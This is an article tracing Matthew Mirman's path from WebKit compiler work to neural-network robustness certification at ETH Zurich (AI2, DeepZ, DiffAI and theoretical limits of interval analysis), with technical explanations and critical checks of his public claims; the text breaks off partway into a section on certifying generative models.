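# Matthew Mirman: from neural network verification at ETH Zurich to founding Anarchy

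## Education, the ETH Zurich laboratory and its collaborators

Matthew Mirman is a computer scientist who spent five years at ETH Zurich working on mathematical proofs about the behaviour of neural networks. In 2022 Mirman finished a doctorate there and founded the company that became Anarchy, a maker of open-source software for running language models. Anarchy later criticised "AI safety rhetoric", which is odd given Mirman's earlier work. Mirman's ETH Zurich profile page listed "AI Safety" as a research interest, and a proof is about the strictest guarantee that anyone can ask of an AI system.

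### From Carnegie Mellon to Apple and Zurich

Mirman studied computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for a bachelor's degree (August 2009 to May 2012) and then a master's (August 2012 to May 2014). Mirman describes the subject of the master's work as "meta-programming CoC logic languages" on the start-up investor Y Combinator's *TruthSuite* page. CoC stands for the calculus of constructions, a formal system in which a type can express a theorem and a program of that type is its proof. Mirman's later conference profile, *Matthew Mirman*, still lists type theory, alongside safe machine learning.

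By April 2014, a month before the master's ended, Mirman was writing compiler code at Apple for the part of the WebKit browser engine that runs JavaScript in web pages. The best-documented example is a patch titled *Inlining native functions into the JavaScript in the FTL* (Mirman, 2014). The FTL was WebKit's most aggressive optimising compiler. JavaScript programs constantly call built-in functions such as the random number generator, and each call takes a little time. The patch let the compiler copy the function's body into the compiled program instead.

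Reviewers in the WebKit bug tracker asked several times for measurements, and Mirman eventually reported that one test loop of a hundred million iterations ran about 1.1 times as fast. The patch was merged, removed because it changed a version-controlled file at every build, and merged again on 5 June 2014. WebKit developers switched the feature off later that year because of build failures and deleted it in 2015, when one of them judged it "probably beyond saving". Mirman was still fixing compiler bugs in July 2015, as WebKit's *ChangeLog 2015 07 23* (2015) shows.

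In a Y Combinator profile, Mirman values the Apple optimisations at "a billion dollars in time wasted waiting for pages to load", but gives no calculation. The inlining feature was short-lived, so it could not have contributed much to that sum.

In January 2017 Mirman began doctoral study under Martin Vechev at ETH's Secure, Reliable and Intelligent Systems Lab. The thesis, *Certified Deep Learning: Verification and Training*, followed in 2022, according to the bibliography page *Matthew Mirman*. The move from compilers to neural networks was smaller than it looks because the lab's main tool for studying neural networks was abstract interpretation, a method from program analysis that the WebKit compiler also used.

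### Attacking a network and certifying it

An image classifier takes in the brightness of every pixel, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that the network misclassifies after a change too small for a person to notice. Attackers can also use larger changes that still wouldn't fool a person. *AI2* (2018), by Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, shows a handwritten 0 that an ordinary network classified as a 9 after the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, added a pattern of noise.

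Robustness rules out such cases. A network is ε-robust at an input x if it gives the same class to every input x′ that satisfies |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each pixel i. The definition applies to one input at a time, so a network can be ε-robust at one picture of an 8 but not at another.

The property can be tested with an attack or proved by certification. An attack searches the permitted region for an input that the network misclassifies. If it finds one, the property does not hold, but if it finds none, a better attack may still succeed. In *Safe and Robust Deep Learning*, a talk on the Zurich group's research, Singh likened this to software testing, which gives no full guarantee. Certifying a network at an input means proving that the region contains no misclassified input.

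There are too many possible inputs to check one by one. Gehr and colleagues took a picture of an 8 and allowed only its 84 brightest pixels to become brighter, which still permits more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different images. Exact solvers avoid enumeration by turning the network into a logical formula, but they have to consider two cases for each ReLU, the operation max(0, x) that most neurons in these networks apply. Because x can be negative or not, the number of combinations can double with every neuron.

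Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing programs, uses approximation instead of exact calculation. If all the permitted versions of the 8 are treated as a cloud of points, the method encloses the cloud in a simple shape and passes that shape through the network layer by layer, keeping it large enough to hold every point that could come out. If the final shape lies wholly inside the region where "8" has the highest score, the network is proven to classify every permitted version as an 8. If part of the shape lies outside that region, the result is inconclusive, because that part may contain a real adversarial example or only points added by the approximation. The method is therefore sound, since whatever it proves is true, but incomplete, since it fails to prove some true properties.

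How much it misses depends on the shape. Gehr and colleagues give an example with four inputs, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and a layer that computes y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂. The task is to prove that y₁ never falls below −2, which is true because the four values are −1, 1, −1 and 2.

- Box analysis keeps one independent range per number, here x₁ from 0 to 2 and x₂ from 1 to 3. The lowest result compatible with those ranges is 2·0 − 3 = −3, so the proof fails. The culprit is the point (0, 3), which lies in the box but was never an input.
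- A zonotope also records how the numbers vary together. It writes x₁ = 1 + 0.5a + 0.5b and x₂ = 2 + 0.5a + 0.5c, where a, b and c each lie between −1 and 1. The shared term a partly cancels in the subtraction, which leaves y₁ = 0.5a + b − 0.5c. Its minimum is exactly −2, and the proof succeeds.

General polyhedra fit more tightly still, at a price. On the smallest networks in the AI2 study they took several days.

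### AI2

Gehr and colleagues first applied this idea to networks of a realistic size in a system called AI2. Its main technical step was to rewrite common layers as matrix operations with case distinctions. A convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across an image, becomes one large matrix. A max pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each patch, becomes a choice among cases, one for each possible position of the maximum. For a ReLU, AI2 cuts the shape in two at zero, flattens the negative part to zero and encloses both pieces in a new shape. Cutting and enclosing can both add empty space. To limit this, AI2 can carry a set of up to N zonotopes instead of one, which takes more time.

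The researchers tested AI2 on MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. They chose ten images from each and six strengths of brightening, which gave 60 properties to prove per network. Unlike the ε-changes described above, these changes could only brighten pixels, and only those already within δ of full brightness. Each of those pixels could change independently of the others.

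On the convolutional networks, the larger of which had about 53,000 neurons, AI2 finished within a minute and a half for MNIST and within an hour for CIFAR-10. It proved every property at the smallest strength, δ = 0.001, and at least one at the largest, 0.085. The choice of shape mattered a great deal on MNIST, where zonotopes proved 80% of the properties at δ = 0.025 and 0.045 and Box proved none. On the largest fully connected MNIST network, which had nine layers of 200 neurons, zonotopes proved 43 of the 60 properties and Box proved 11.

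The researchers compared AI2 with Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017 and the leading system of the time. With an hour allowed per property, Reluplex proved 3 of 60 properties on a network with six layers of 200 neurons, while AI2, using sets of 64 zonotopes, proved 57. On the nine-layer network, Reluplex proved none and AI2 proved 45. Without the time limit, Reluplex often ran for more than a day. However, it found counterexamples to some of the properties on the largest network. AI2 by design cannot do this, so when it fails to prove a property, the property may still be true.

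Mirman's Y Combinator profile later gave the starting point of the doctoral research as "10 neuron toy nets in hours". Gehr and colleagues mention an earlier abstraction method that had worked only on a network of 6 neurons, but they found that Reluplex could handle up to 600 neurons, typically within minutes. The advance was large even compared with Reluplex. However, ten images per collection is a small sample, and brightening is a mild change.

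The paper's last experiment mattered for Mirman's next work. The researchers trained the same MNIST network in four ways, once normally and three times with published defences against attacks. For 20 random images, they measured how far AI2 could prove the network safe along the direction of the fast gradient sign attack. The average distance was 0.026 for the normal network, 0.031 and 0.042 for two of the defences, and 0.209 for the third, a method by Aleksander Madry and colleagues that trains on the results of a stronger, repeated attack. Changing the training, with the same prover, had increased the provable distance eightfold. Each proof covered only a single line of attack and not the whole region around the image, so 0.209 is a much weaker guarantee than the same figure would be for ε-robustness. Still, training against attacks had made the network easier to verify without being designed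 to, so training for provability itself was an obvious thing to try.

### DeepZ

AI2's weakness was how it handled the ReLU. It cut zonotopes and rejoined them, which is slow and produces a loose shape. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), Singh, Gehr, Mirman (the third author) and colleagues introduced DeepZ, a system that replaced this procedure with a formula.

Suppose the input x of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is positive, the ReLU changes nothing; if u is zero or less, the output is zero. In both cases the zonotope stays exact. Only when the range straddles zero does DeepZ have to approximate, and it then encloses the bent graph of the function in a parallelogram with two vertical sides. Singh and colleagues proved that the parallelogram has the smallest possible area when its other two sides have the slope λ = u / (u − l). The output becomes

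y = λx + μ + μe, with μ = −ul / (2(u − l)),

where e is a new unknown between −1 and 1. For a range from −1 to 1 this gives λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/4, so that y lies somewhere between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. DeepZ cuts and rejoins nothing, and it can treat all the neurons of a layer in parallel.

The paper also gave similar formulas for the sigmoid and tanh functions, which AI2 did not cover, extended the analysis to residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, and accounted for rounding. Computers store decimals with small errors, and a proof that ignores them may be false for the network as it actually runs. DeepZ rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its proofs hold despite these errors.

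This time the test was ε-robustness proper, on the first 100 test images of each collection. On a small network of 610 neurons DeepZ was much faster and more precise than AI2. It matched the precision of Fast-Lin, a competing certifier from 2018, and ran up to 2.5 times as fast. The results for the large networks were these:

| Network | Images | Hidden neurons | ε | Share verified | Average time |
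|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvBig | MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| ConvBig | MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| ConvBig | MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| Skip (residual) | MNIST | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| ConvSuper | MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| ConvBig | CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

The researchers had trained every network in the table with DiffAI, the lab's system for making networks easier to certify, so the figures reflect the training as much as the prover. Colour photographs also remained hard to certify. DeepZ certified only half of the CIFAR-10 images, even with ε smaller by a factor of more than 16.

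### Who worked on what

In computer science papers, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is usually the supervisor. Vechev is the last author of all the ETH papers on Mirman's profile page. At the time of DeepZ, Vechev was also affiliated with a company, DeepCode, so the lab already had ties to business.

Timon Gehr, first author of AI2, was Mirman's most frequent collaborator after Vechev. They also worked together on DeepZ, DiffAI, a later paper on certification with generative models, and Mirman's one ETH paper outside robustness, *Training Neural Machines with Trace-Based Supervision* (2018). Mirman was first author of that paper, which dealt with neural networks that imitate a computer with memory and how to train them on the intermediate steps of a computation as well as its result.

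Gagandeep Singh led the work on increasingly precise provers, which continued largely without Mirman after DeepZ. Singh, Gehr, Markus Püschel and Vechev developed the next certifier, DeepPoly. The group combined its provers in a common tool, ERAN. In his talk, Singh reported that ERAN resolved a problem about an aircraft collision-avoidance network in 227 seconds, compared with more than 32 hours for Reluplex. Singh joined Mirman as second author of a 2019 paper on defending residual networks. He has continued to work on the subject, and a monograph by Singh and others (2025) surveys abstract interpretation for neural networks, including its use to guide training.

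Maximilian Baader's papers with Mirman were theoretical. Baader was first author of *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020) and second author, after Mirman, of *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (2022). Both are about what can be proved in principle with Box analysis, which uses the crudest of the shapes. This question had become pressing because Mirman had moved from building better provers to building networks that even a crude prover could handle.

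## Training neural networks so that their robustness can be proved

AI2 and DeepZ analyse finished networks. If their bounds are too loose, tightening them takes a more precise prover, which is usually slower. In *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) instead tried keeping a fast prover and changing the network until the prover succeeds. They built the method into DiffAI, the system used to train the networks in the DeepZ table above.

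### From the worst case to an upper bound

Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that is high when the network classifies its training images badly. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. To train for robustness, the loss has to cover the whole region around an image. For an image x with correct class y, the worst-case loss is

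L(x, y) = max (score of class j at x′ − score of class y at x′),

where the maximum runs over every x′ within ε of x and every wrong class j. If L is negative, the correct class wins everywhere in the region, so the network is ε-robust at x and also right about it.

Computing L exactly is as hard as exact verification, so Madry's attack-based training instead uses the worst x′ that an attack can find. This gives only a lower bound on L, since a better attack might find a worse x′, and reducing a lower bound does not necessarily reduce L. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). They attacked a small, seemingly robust network on a picture of an 8, using 200 steps and ten random restarts, and the network still classified it correctly. An exhaustive search of the same region found a picture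 that the network classified as a 2.

DiffAI uses abstract interpretation to compute an upper bound on L, and trains the network to minimise that bound. The bound is the largest value of "wrong score minus correct score" in the shape that comes out of the network. The shape includes all the real outputs, and usually some impossible ones, so the bound can never be smaller than L. If training brings the bound below zero, this proves that the correct score is higher than the wrong one for every input considered.

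### The rules for each layer

DiffAI can use a Box, a zonotope or a mixture of the two called a hybrid zonotope, which Goubault and Putot introduced for program analysis in 2008. A hybrid zonotope describes each neuron by a centre, a private radius and a list of coefficients. The private radius works as in a Box, and the coefficients multiply unknowns that the neurons share, as in a zonotope. A neuron's range is its centre plus or minus the sum of its private radius and the absolute values of its coefficients.

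In the table, W holds the weights of a linear layer, b its constants, and A the same weights with all minus signs removed.

| Shape | Stored values | Linear layer | ReLU, if the range l to u straddles zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | centre c, private radius r | c becomes Wc + b, r becomes Ar | The new range is 0 to u |
| Zonotope | centre c, shared coefficients E | c becomes Wc + b, E becomes WE | A band encloses the ReLU's graph, and its width needs a new shared unknown |
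| Hybrid zonotope | c, r and E | All three change as above | A band encloses the graph, and its width goes into r |

Most of the difference in precision comes from the minus signs in W, which let errors with opposite signs cancel, whereas with A errors can only add up.

That precision takes a lot of computation, because a layer has to process every shared unknown. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so a full zonotope starts with up to 3,072 shared unknowns and gains another at every ReLU whose range straddles zero. In a hybrid zonotope the ReLUs only enlarge the private radii, so the number of shared unknowns does not grow with depth.

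The band around the ReLU can be flat or diagonal. A flat band from 0 to u discards everything known about how the neuron varies with others. A diagonal band from x to x − l keeps that information, and it contains the ReLU because the ReLU never raises x by more than −l. The flat band has height u and the diagonal one has height −l, so the diagonal band is much tighter for a range from −0.2 to 1 (0.2 against 1), while the flat one is much tighter for a range from −1 to 0.2. Mirman and colleagues offered rules of both kinds, as well as rules that switch between them or blend them.

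These calculations use only multiplications, additions, absolute values and maxima, which have a derivative almost everywhere. Standard deep learning software can therefore calculate how the bound depends on every weight, as it does for an ordinary loss. The operations also run in parallel on graphics processors. AI2's cutting and rejoining was much less suited to differentiation or parallel computation.

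### A network that Box cannot certify

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0.5 and 1.5. The correct class scores x₁ + x₂, and the only other class scores x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. The correct class always scores 0.5 higher, so the network is robust.

Box analysis finds that the correct class's score lies between 1 and 3 and the rival's between 0.5 and 2.5. Subtracting the correct class's lowest score from the rival's highest gives an upper bound of 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 on the rival's lead. Because this bound is positive, it doesn't prove that the correct class always scores higher. The two extremes cannot occur together, since one needs large inputs and the other small ones, but a Box doesn't record this.

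In a zonotope, x₁ = 1 + 0.5a and x₂ = 1 + 0.5b. The scores become 2 + 0.5a + 0.5b and 1.5 + 0.5a + 0.5b. Subtracting the first from the second cancels the shared terms and leaves exactly −0.5.

Training can also make the Box succeed. Raising either of the rival's weights by a small amount raises the Box bound by 1.5 times that amount, because the rival's highest score occurs where both inputs are 1.5. One gradient step of size 0.1 on these two weights therefore lowers each from 1 to 0.85, and the bound falls from 1.5 to 1.05. If training eventually changes the rival's score to 0.2x₁ + 0.2x₂, its highest value is 0.6 and the Box bound is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, which proves robustness. The true worst case also improves, from −0.5 to −0.8, but the bound falls much further, so the gap between them shrinks from 2.0 to 0.4.

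DiffAI does not minimise the bound alone, because a network could satisfy it and still classify ordinary pictures poorly. The combined loss is

λ · softplus(bound) + cross-entropy, with λ = 0.1.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is higher when the network gives less probability to the correct class of the unchanged image. Softplus is the function ln(1 + eᵗ). It nearly equals the bound when the bound is large and positive, and flattens out towards zero when the bound is very negative, so images that are already safely certified have little effect on training. In the example, measured at the centre of the region, the loss falls from 0.170 + 0.474 = 0.644 to 0.051 + 0.184 = 0.235. Both terms fall here, but in a real network they often conflict, because the large weights that help to separate similar classes also widen the bounds.

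### What DiffAI achieved

The main results are for ConvSuper, a convolutional network tested on 500 images from each collection. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the network trained with DiffAI misclassified 1.0% of the unchanged images, and the researchers proved that no attack could push the error above 3.6%. For the same network with attack-based training, they could prove only that the error would stay below 88.8%. That figure counts every image for which they could not rule out a successful attack, so the attack-trained network may be much safer than it suggests.

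Training for provable robustness reduced accuracy much more on colour photographs. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.007, it raised test error on unchanged pictures from 37.4% to 52.8%. This version of ConvSuper had about 124,000 neurons, more than twice as many as the largest network in the AI2 study.

Before DiffAI, Wong and Kolter (2017) had trained networks on a proven upper bound in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They enclosed each ReLU in a triangle, which turns the search for the worst case into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem with only linear constraints. Solving one for every image would take far too long, so they used duality, a standard result about such problems, to get a valid bound from a single backward pass through a slightly modified network. The slowest part was finding the ranges of the hidden neurons, which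 needed extra passes for every input dimension and every ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative. Training their MNIST network took about five hours and 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

Box bounds take far less computation. Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind put it at about two ordinary passes through the network. In their tests on a small MNIST network, each pass over the training data took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 with Box training, 8.5 with Madry's method and two minutes with a later, faster version of Wong and Kolter's method.

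They also got better results with Box than DiffAI had, by making three changes. They replaced the softplus term with a cross-entropy computed from the worst-case scores. They started training with ε = 0 and raised it slowly, which was necessary for stable results. Finally, they merged the last layer with the final subtraction. In the example above, this means computing the difference between the two scores before applying Box. The difference is 0·x₁ + 0·x₂ − 0.5, so even Box analysis gives exactly −0.5.

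| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Error on unchanged images | Proven limit on error under attack | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter | 1.80% | 5.82% | 10,000 |
| Mirman and colleagues (DiffAI) | 1.0% | 3.6% | 500 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 1.06% | 2.23% | 10,000 |

The networks and provers differ between the rows, and DiffAI's 3.6% is only 18 of 500 images, so another sample could easily have moved it by a percentage point. Still, the bound that needs less computation was clearly at least competitive with the more elaborate one.

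More surprisingly, the Box bound became tight. At ε = 0.3, Box analysis alone proved that a Box-trained MNIST network's error was at most 8.21%, and an exact solver given up to ten minutes per image only lowered this bound to 8.05%. Training had changed the network so much that the crude method lost almost no precision, as in the two-input example. Gowal and colleagues presented this as a correction to earlier papers, including Mirman's, which had suggested that better results required tighter shapes such as zonotopes. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, where Box gave 55.88% and the exact solver 49.98%. Even so, Box is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

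### Abstract layers and deeper networks

Each layer of a deep network can widen the bounds it receives, so their looseness may grow exponentially. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019) found in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* that in networks such as ResNet-18 the bounds could become too large for the computer to represent before the analysis reached the final layer, which left no usable loss to minimise.

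The idea for abstract layers came from program verification, where programmers add annotations that help a prover but have no effect when the program runs. An abstract layer likewise leaves ordinary inputs unchanged and alters only the shape that the analysis passes through the neural network.

A correlation layer turns the private radii of selected neurons into shared coefficients. The shape still contains the same points, but later layers can cancel errors. In the two-input example, a Box enters with private radii of 0.5 for x₁ and x₂. A correlation layer converts these into the shared terms 0.5a and 0.5b, and the bound improves from 1.5 to −0.5. The researchers put such a layer before the last linear layer of all their networks, which fixes the weakness that Gowal's team had removed by merging. A decorrelation layer does the reverse. It adds the absolute values of the least important shared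 coefficients to the private radii, which makes the shape larger but faster to process. For networks where the bounds still overflowed, the researchers added a loss in the middle of the network that penalises overlap between neurons' ranges. This loss doesn't prove robustness, but it gives training a usable signal.

The paper's other contribution is a small language for describing training objectives. `Point` is the ordinary loss on the unchanged image, and `Box` is the loss on the Box bound. `Sub` shrinks the region, and `Mix` takes a weighted average of two losses. In this language, a simplified version of the DeepMind recipe is `Mix(Point, Sub(s, Box), t)`, where s rises from 0 to 1 during training and t rises from 0 to 0.5.

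The language made it easy to try alternatives. The most useful one places a small box around a random point of the permitted region, rather than around the image itself as the DeepMind recipe does. The box grows during training, which covers all parts of the region from the start. The researchers reasoned that the last step should be easier for a network that is already slightly less than ε-robust at all the surrounding points. Other versions replaced the unchanged image with an adversarial example.

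They tested all this on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images with ε = 8/255, a larger change than in the 2018 experiments. "Certified" in the table is the share of images for which they proved robustness.

| Network | Neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall | 4,852 | 0.13 million | 42.6% | 24.9% |
| ConvLargeIBP | 229,576 | 7.0 million | 46.2% | 27.2% |
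| ResNet-Tiny | 312,000 | 18 million | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 558,000 | 15 million | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-Large | 640,000 | 66 million | 38.1% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 967,000 | 25 million | 35.1% | 19.5% |
| DenseNet-100 | 4.5 million | 0.75 million | 36.4% | 21.9% |

Certifying anything in a network of 4.5 million neurons was an advance in scale. The DeepMind team's largest network for CIFAR-10 had about 230,000, although their paper also includes a network with 1.8 million neurons for a shrunken version of the ImageNet photograph collection.

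But the extra size did not improve the results. ConvSmall, which appears only in the paper's appendix, has about a thousandth as many neurons as DenseNet-100 and does better on both measures. Gowal and colleagues certified about 32% of the images at the same ε with their 230,000-neuron network. In ordinary image recognition, by contrast, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 are much more accurate than small convolutional networks and classify more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

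The abstract layers also contributed less than their prominence in the paper suggests. ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 used only the standard one before the last layer. On ResNet-Tiny, a carefully chosen set raised the certified share from 17.7% to 19.6% under one training scheme but lengthened training by about 70%. Under the DeepMind recipe, the same set lowered the share from 19.6% to 19.2%.

The training schemes mattered more. On SkipNet-18, a network the same size as ResNet-18, the DeepMind recipe reached only 10.2% accuracy, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. Training with boxes around random points raised accuracy to 28.5%, with 20.5% certified. Adding abstract layers then raised accuracy by one percentage point but lowered the certified share by two.

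Mirman and colleagues suspected that the largest networks were trainable because of their residual connections. With these shortcuts, a network can first learn to classify provably through a few layers, then use the others only where they do little harm to the bounds. ResNet-Large fits this explanation, because its shortest path from input to output is longer than that of any other network, and the researchers could certify only 3.0% of its answers. However, they also stopped its training early, after 100 passes over the data. If the explanation is right, the number of neurons overstates the size of network the method can handle, since much of a certified DenseNet-100 may be contributing very little.

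### Mirman's claims to invention and scale

According to his Y Combinator biography, Mirman "invented differentiable abstract interpretation and provable training" and scaled verified machine learning to "100m neuron nets in milliseconds".

Mirman can fairly claim to have introduced differentiable abstract interpretation, if he shares the credit with Gehr and Vechev. The 2018 paper, with Mirman as first author, introduced the method under that name. The DeepMind researchers, who were competitors, cite it as the source of training with geometric shapes and as one of two earlier papers that had studied Box bounds for training, the other being their own.

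Others had worked on "provable training" before Mirman's 2018 paper. Wong and Kolter posted their paper in November 2017, eight months before Mirman's appeared at the same conference as theirs. They mention a method by Hein and Andriushchenko with guarantees for two-layer networks, and concurrent work by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang that limited the error on MNIST to 35%. Mirman's 2018 paper credits Kolter and Wong with an earlier certified defence, and Mirman and colleagues in 2019 list both their method and Raghunathan's among the "first attempts" at training provably robust networks. The biography may be using "provable training" loosely to mean the particular kind that DiffAI does, but a reader who doesn't know the field would take it to mean the whole idea.

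Neither paper supports the figure of 100 million neurons. The largest network in the 2018 paper had about 124,000 neurons, and the largest in the 2019 paper had 4.5 million, which is still 22 times smaller. Confusing neurons with parameters would not explain the figure either, since the network with the most parameters, ResNet-Large, had 66 million.

"Milliseconds" is more plausible. One pass through 50,000 training images took 727 seconds with DenseNet-100, or about 15 milliseconds per image, including generating attacks and updating the weights. Computing a Box bound alone should be faster. DeepZ's more precise analysis took seconds or even minutes per image on much smaller networks.

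Mirman had described the same research more carefully before starting the company. In the abstract of a March 2022 talk, NYU's *Trustworthy Deep Learning* (2022), Mirman wrote of verifying networks "orders of magnitude larger" than earlier work could verify. This is accurate if earlier work means exact solvers such as Reluplex. Mirman did not claim in the abstract to have invented provable training.

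## What interval proofs can and cannot achieve

In 2019 the best certified result on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was still DeepMind's 32%, from a network that classified only 49% of the unchanged images correctly, while ordinary networks classified more than 95% correctly. Either researchers had not yet found networks that were both accurate and certifiable with Box analysis, or Box analysis was too imprecise for any to exist. Mirman, Baader and Vechev studied this question in two papers that seem at first to give opposite answers.

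### Some network always suits Box analysis

By a classical result, the universal approximation theorem, neural networks can imitate any continuous function as closely as one likes. That does not settle the matter, because two networks can compute the same function and still get very different Box bounds. Take the function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Both of these formulas compute it:

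- 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)
- ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x between 0 and 2, the true values lie between 0 and 1. In the first formula, ReLU(x) ranges from 0 to 2 and ReLU(x − 1) from 0 to 1, so Box analysis gives −1 to 2. In the second, the outer ReLU sets negative values to 0, and Box analysis gives exactly 0 to 1.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that a well-behaved version always exists. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set Γ. For every δ > 0 there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B inside Γ,

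[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n♯(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the true minimum and maximum of f on B, and n♯(B) is the range that Box analysis computes for the network. The computed range is therefore wrong by at most δ at either end, and one network achieves this for all boxes at once.

The proof cuts f horizontally into slices at most δ/2 high and represents each with a separate small network. Slices well below the lowest value of f on a given box are computed as exactly "full", and those well above the highest value as exactly "empty". Only four slices can add error, two near each end of the range, and none adds more than its own height.

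Getting an exact "full" is the hard part. The researchers lay a grid over the input space and, for every grid rectangle on which f lies above the slice, add a bump, a small network that outputs 1 on the rectangle and drops to 0 before the next grid point. Any box that fits inside the rectangle gets exactly 1 from that bump. Other bumps may add uncertain positive amounts, but a last step caps the sum at 1, which removes the uncertainty.

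This takes an enormous number of bumps. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and even a grid with three positions per value contains more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ rectangles. Baader and colleagues wanted only to prove that certifiable networks exist, and they offered no training method. They concluded that if training fails to find one, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed. With their construction, every network that anyone could build would be too small, although a cleverer construction might need far fewer neurons.

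### Three points that defeat it

Two years later the same three researchers proved a negative result in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021), the preprint of the 2022 journal paper. They consider three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in the negative class and 0 in the positive class. A network classifies each point by the sign of its output. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the regions around them first touch at radius 1.

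Their corollary is that no feed-forward ReLU network of any size or shape lets Box analysis prove the right class around all three points for every radius below 1. This follows from a more general theorem. Let N be a closed, bounded and non-empty set of inputs on which a ReLU network f takes the same value y. Then there is a box M such that f♯(M) contains y, and M is strictly inside the smallest box around N in every dimension where that smallest box has nonzero width.

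The result for the three points follows from the theorem by contradiction. Suppose that a suitable network exists. Its output is positive everywhere between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it is exactly 0 at −1 and 1. By the theorem, there is a smaller interval, with both ends strictly between −1 and 1, for which the computed range includes 0. Box analysis therefore cannot prove that the output is positive on that interval, which contradicts the assumption. Mirman and colleagues prove the general theorem for each operation in a network, such as addition, copying and ReLU, and then show that it still holds when the operations follow one another.

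The paper also has a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. The points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating classes, and the network must output exactly −1 or 1 at each point. For any α between 0 and 1, no such network can classify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points in a way that Box analysis can prove for radius α. This rules out nine or more points at α = 0.5 and 25 or more at α = 0.1.

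This is because the output has to change direction at every point, which takes neurons with opposing slopes. These slopes cancel in the real output, but Box analysis adds their sizes. A neuron that switches on as x grows also stays on for all larger x, so the imprecision accumulates towards the ends of the row until it exceeds the margin at the first or last point. If no Box proof is required, one hidden layer is always enough, and Mirman and colleagues give a formula for a robust network for any set of labelled points on a line.

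### Why both results are true

A family of tiny networks for the three points shows how the theorems fit together:

f(x) = 1 − s·ReLU(x − c) − s·ReLU(−x − c), with s = 1/(1 − c).

The output is flat at 1 between −c and c, then falls on both sides and reaches 0 at −1 and 1. Every network in the family is therefore robust around the middle point at every radius below 1. Box analysis is exact on the flat part. When the interval extends past the flat part, it subtracts the drops on both sides, as if x could be at both ends at once, so it proves the middle point's class only for radii below (1 + c)/2.

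| Half-width c of the flat part | Slope s | Box proof works for radii below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 |

For any radius below 1, some network in the family works, but no single network works for every such radius. In the existence theorem, the network likewise depends on the tolerance δ, which is chosen first. As the radius approaches 1, the output at the edge of the region approaches 0, so any fixed tolerance eventually exceeds the remaining margin.

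The impossibility theorems are too narrow to explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, although Mirman and colleagues presented them as an explanation. The usual tests on CIFAR-10 require proofs at radii of 2/255 or 8/255. Two photographs of different things usually differ by far more than that in at least one pixel, so hardly anyone needs a proof that reaches the midpoint between them. The limit for networks with one hidden layer does apply at smaller radii, but the networks in these tests have many layers.

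The paper contains some evidence against its own explanation. The theorems do not carry over to functions that both fall and rise, such as the absolute value. If the absolute value is a basic operation, Box analysis can certify all three points at every radius below 1 using the network 1 − |x|. But in the researchers' preliminary experiments, replacing ReLU with such functions made networks no easier to train or certify, although it should have helped if the theoretical limit were the main obstacle.

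A hardness result they cite may matter more in practice. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper by another group, showed that two hidden layers are enough for the existence theorem. It also showed that converting an arbitrary network into a form that suits Box analysis is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method for finding the networks that are known to exist.

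### Turning heads, moustaches and Atari games

All these results concern small, independent changes to each input value. If a person in a photograph turns their head, thousands of pixels change greatly, so no small ball around the first photograph contains the second. A ball large enough to contain both would also contain pictures of almost anything.

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, described such changes with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a picture into a short code and the other turns codes back into pictures. They encoded a photograph of a face and its mirror image. Decoding the points on the straight line between the two codes gives pictures of the head at intermediate angles. The task is to prove that a classifier gives the right answer for every one of these pictures.

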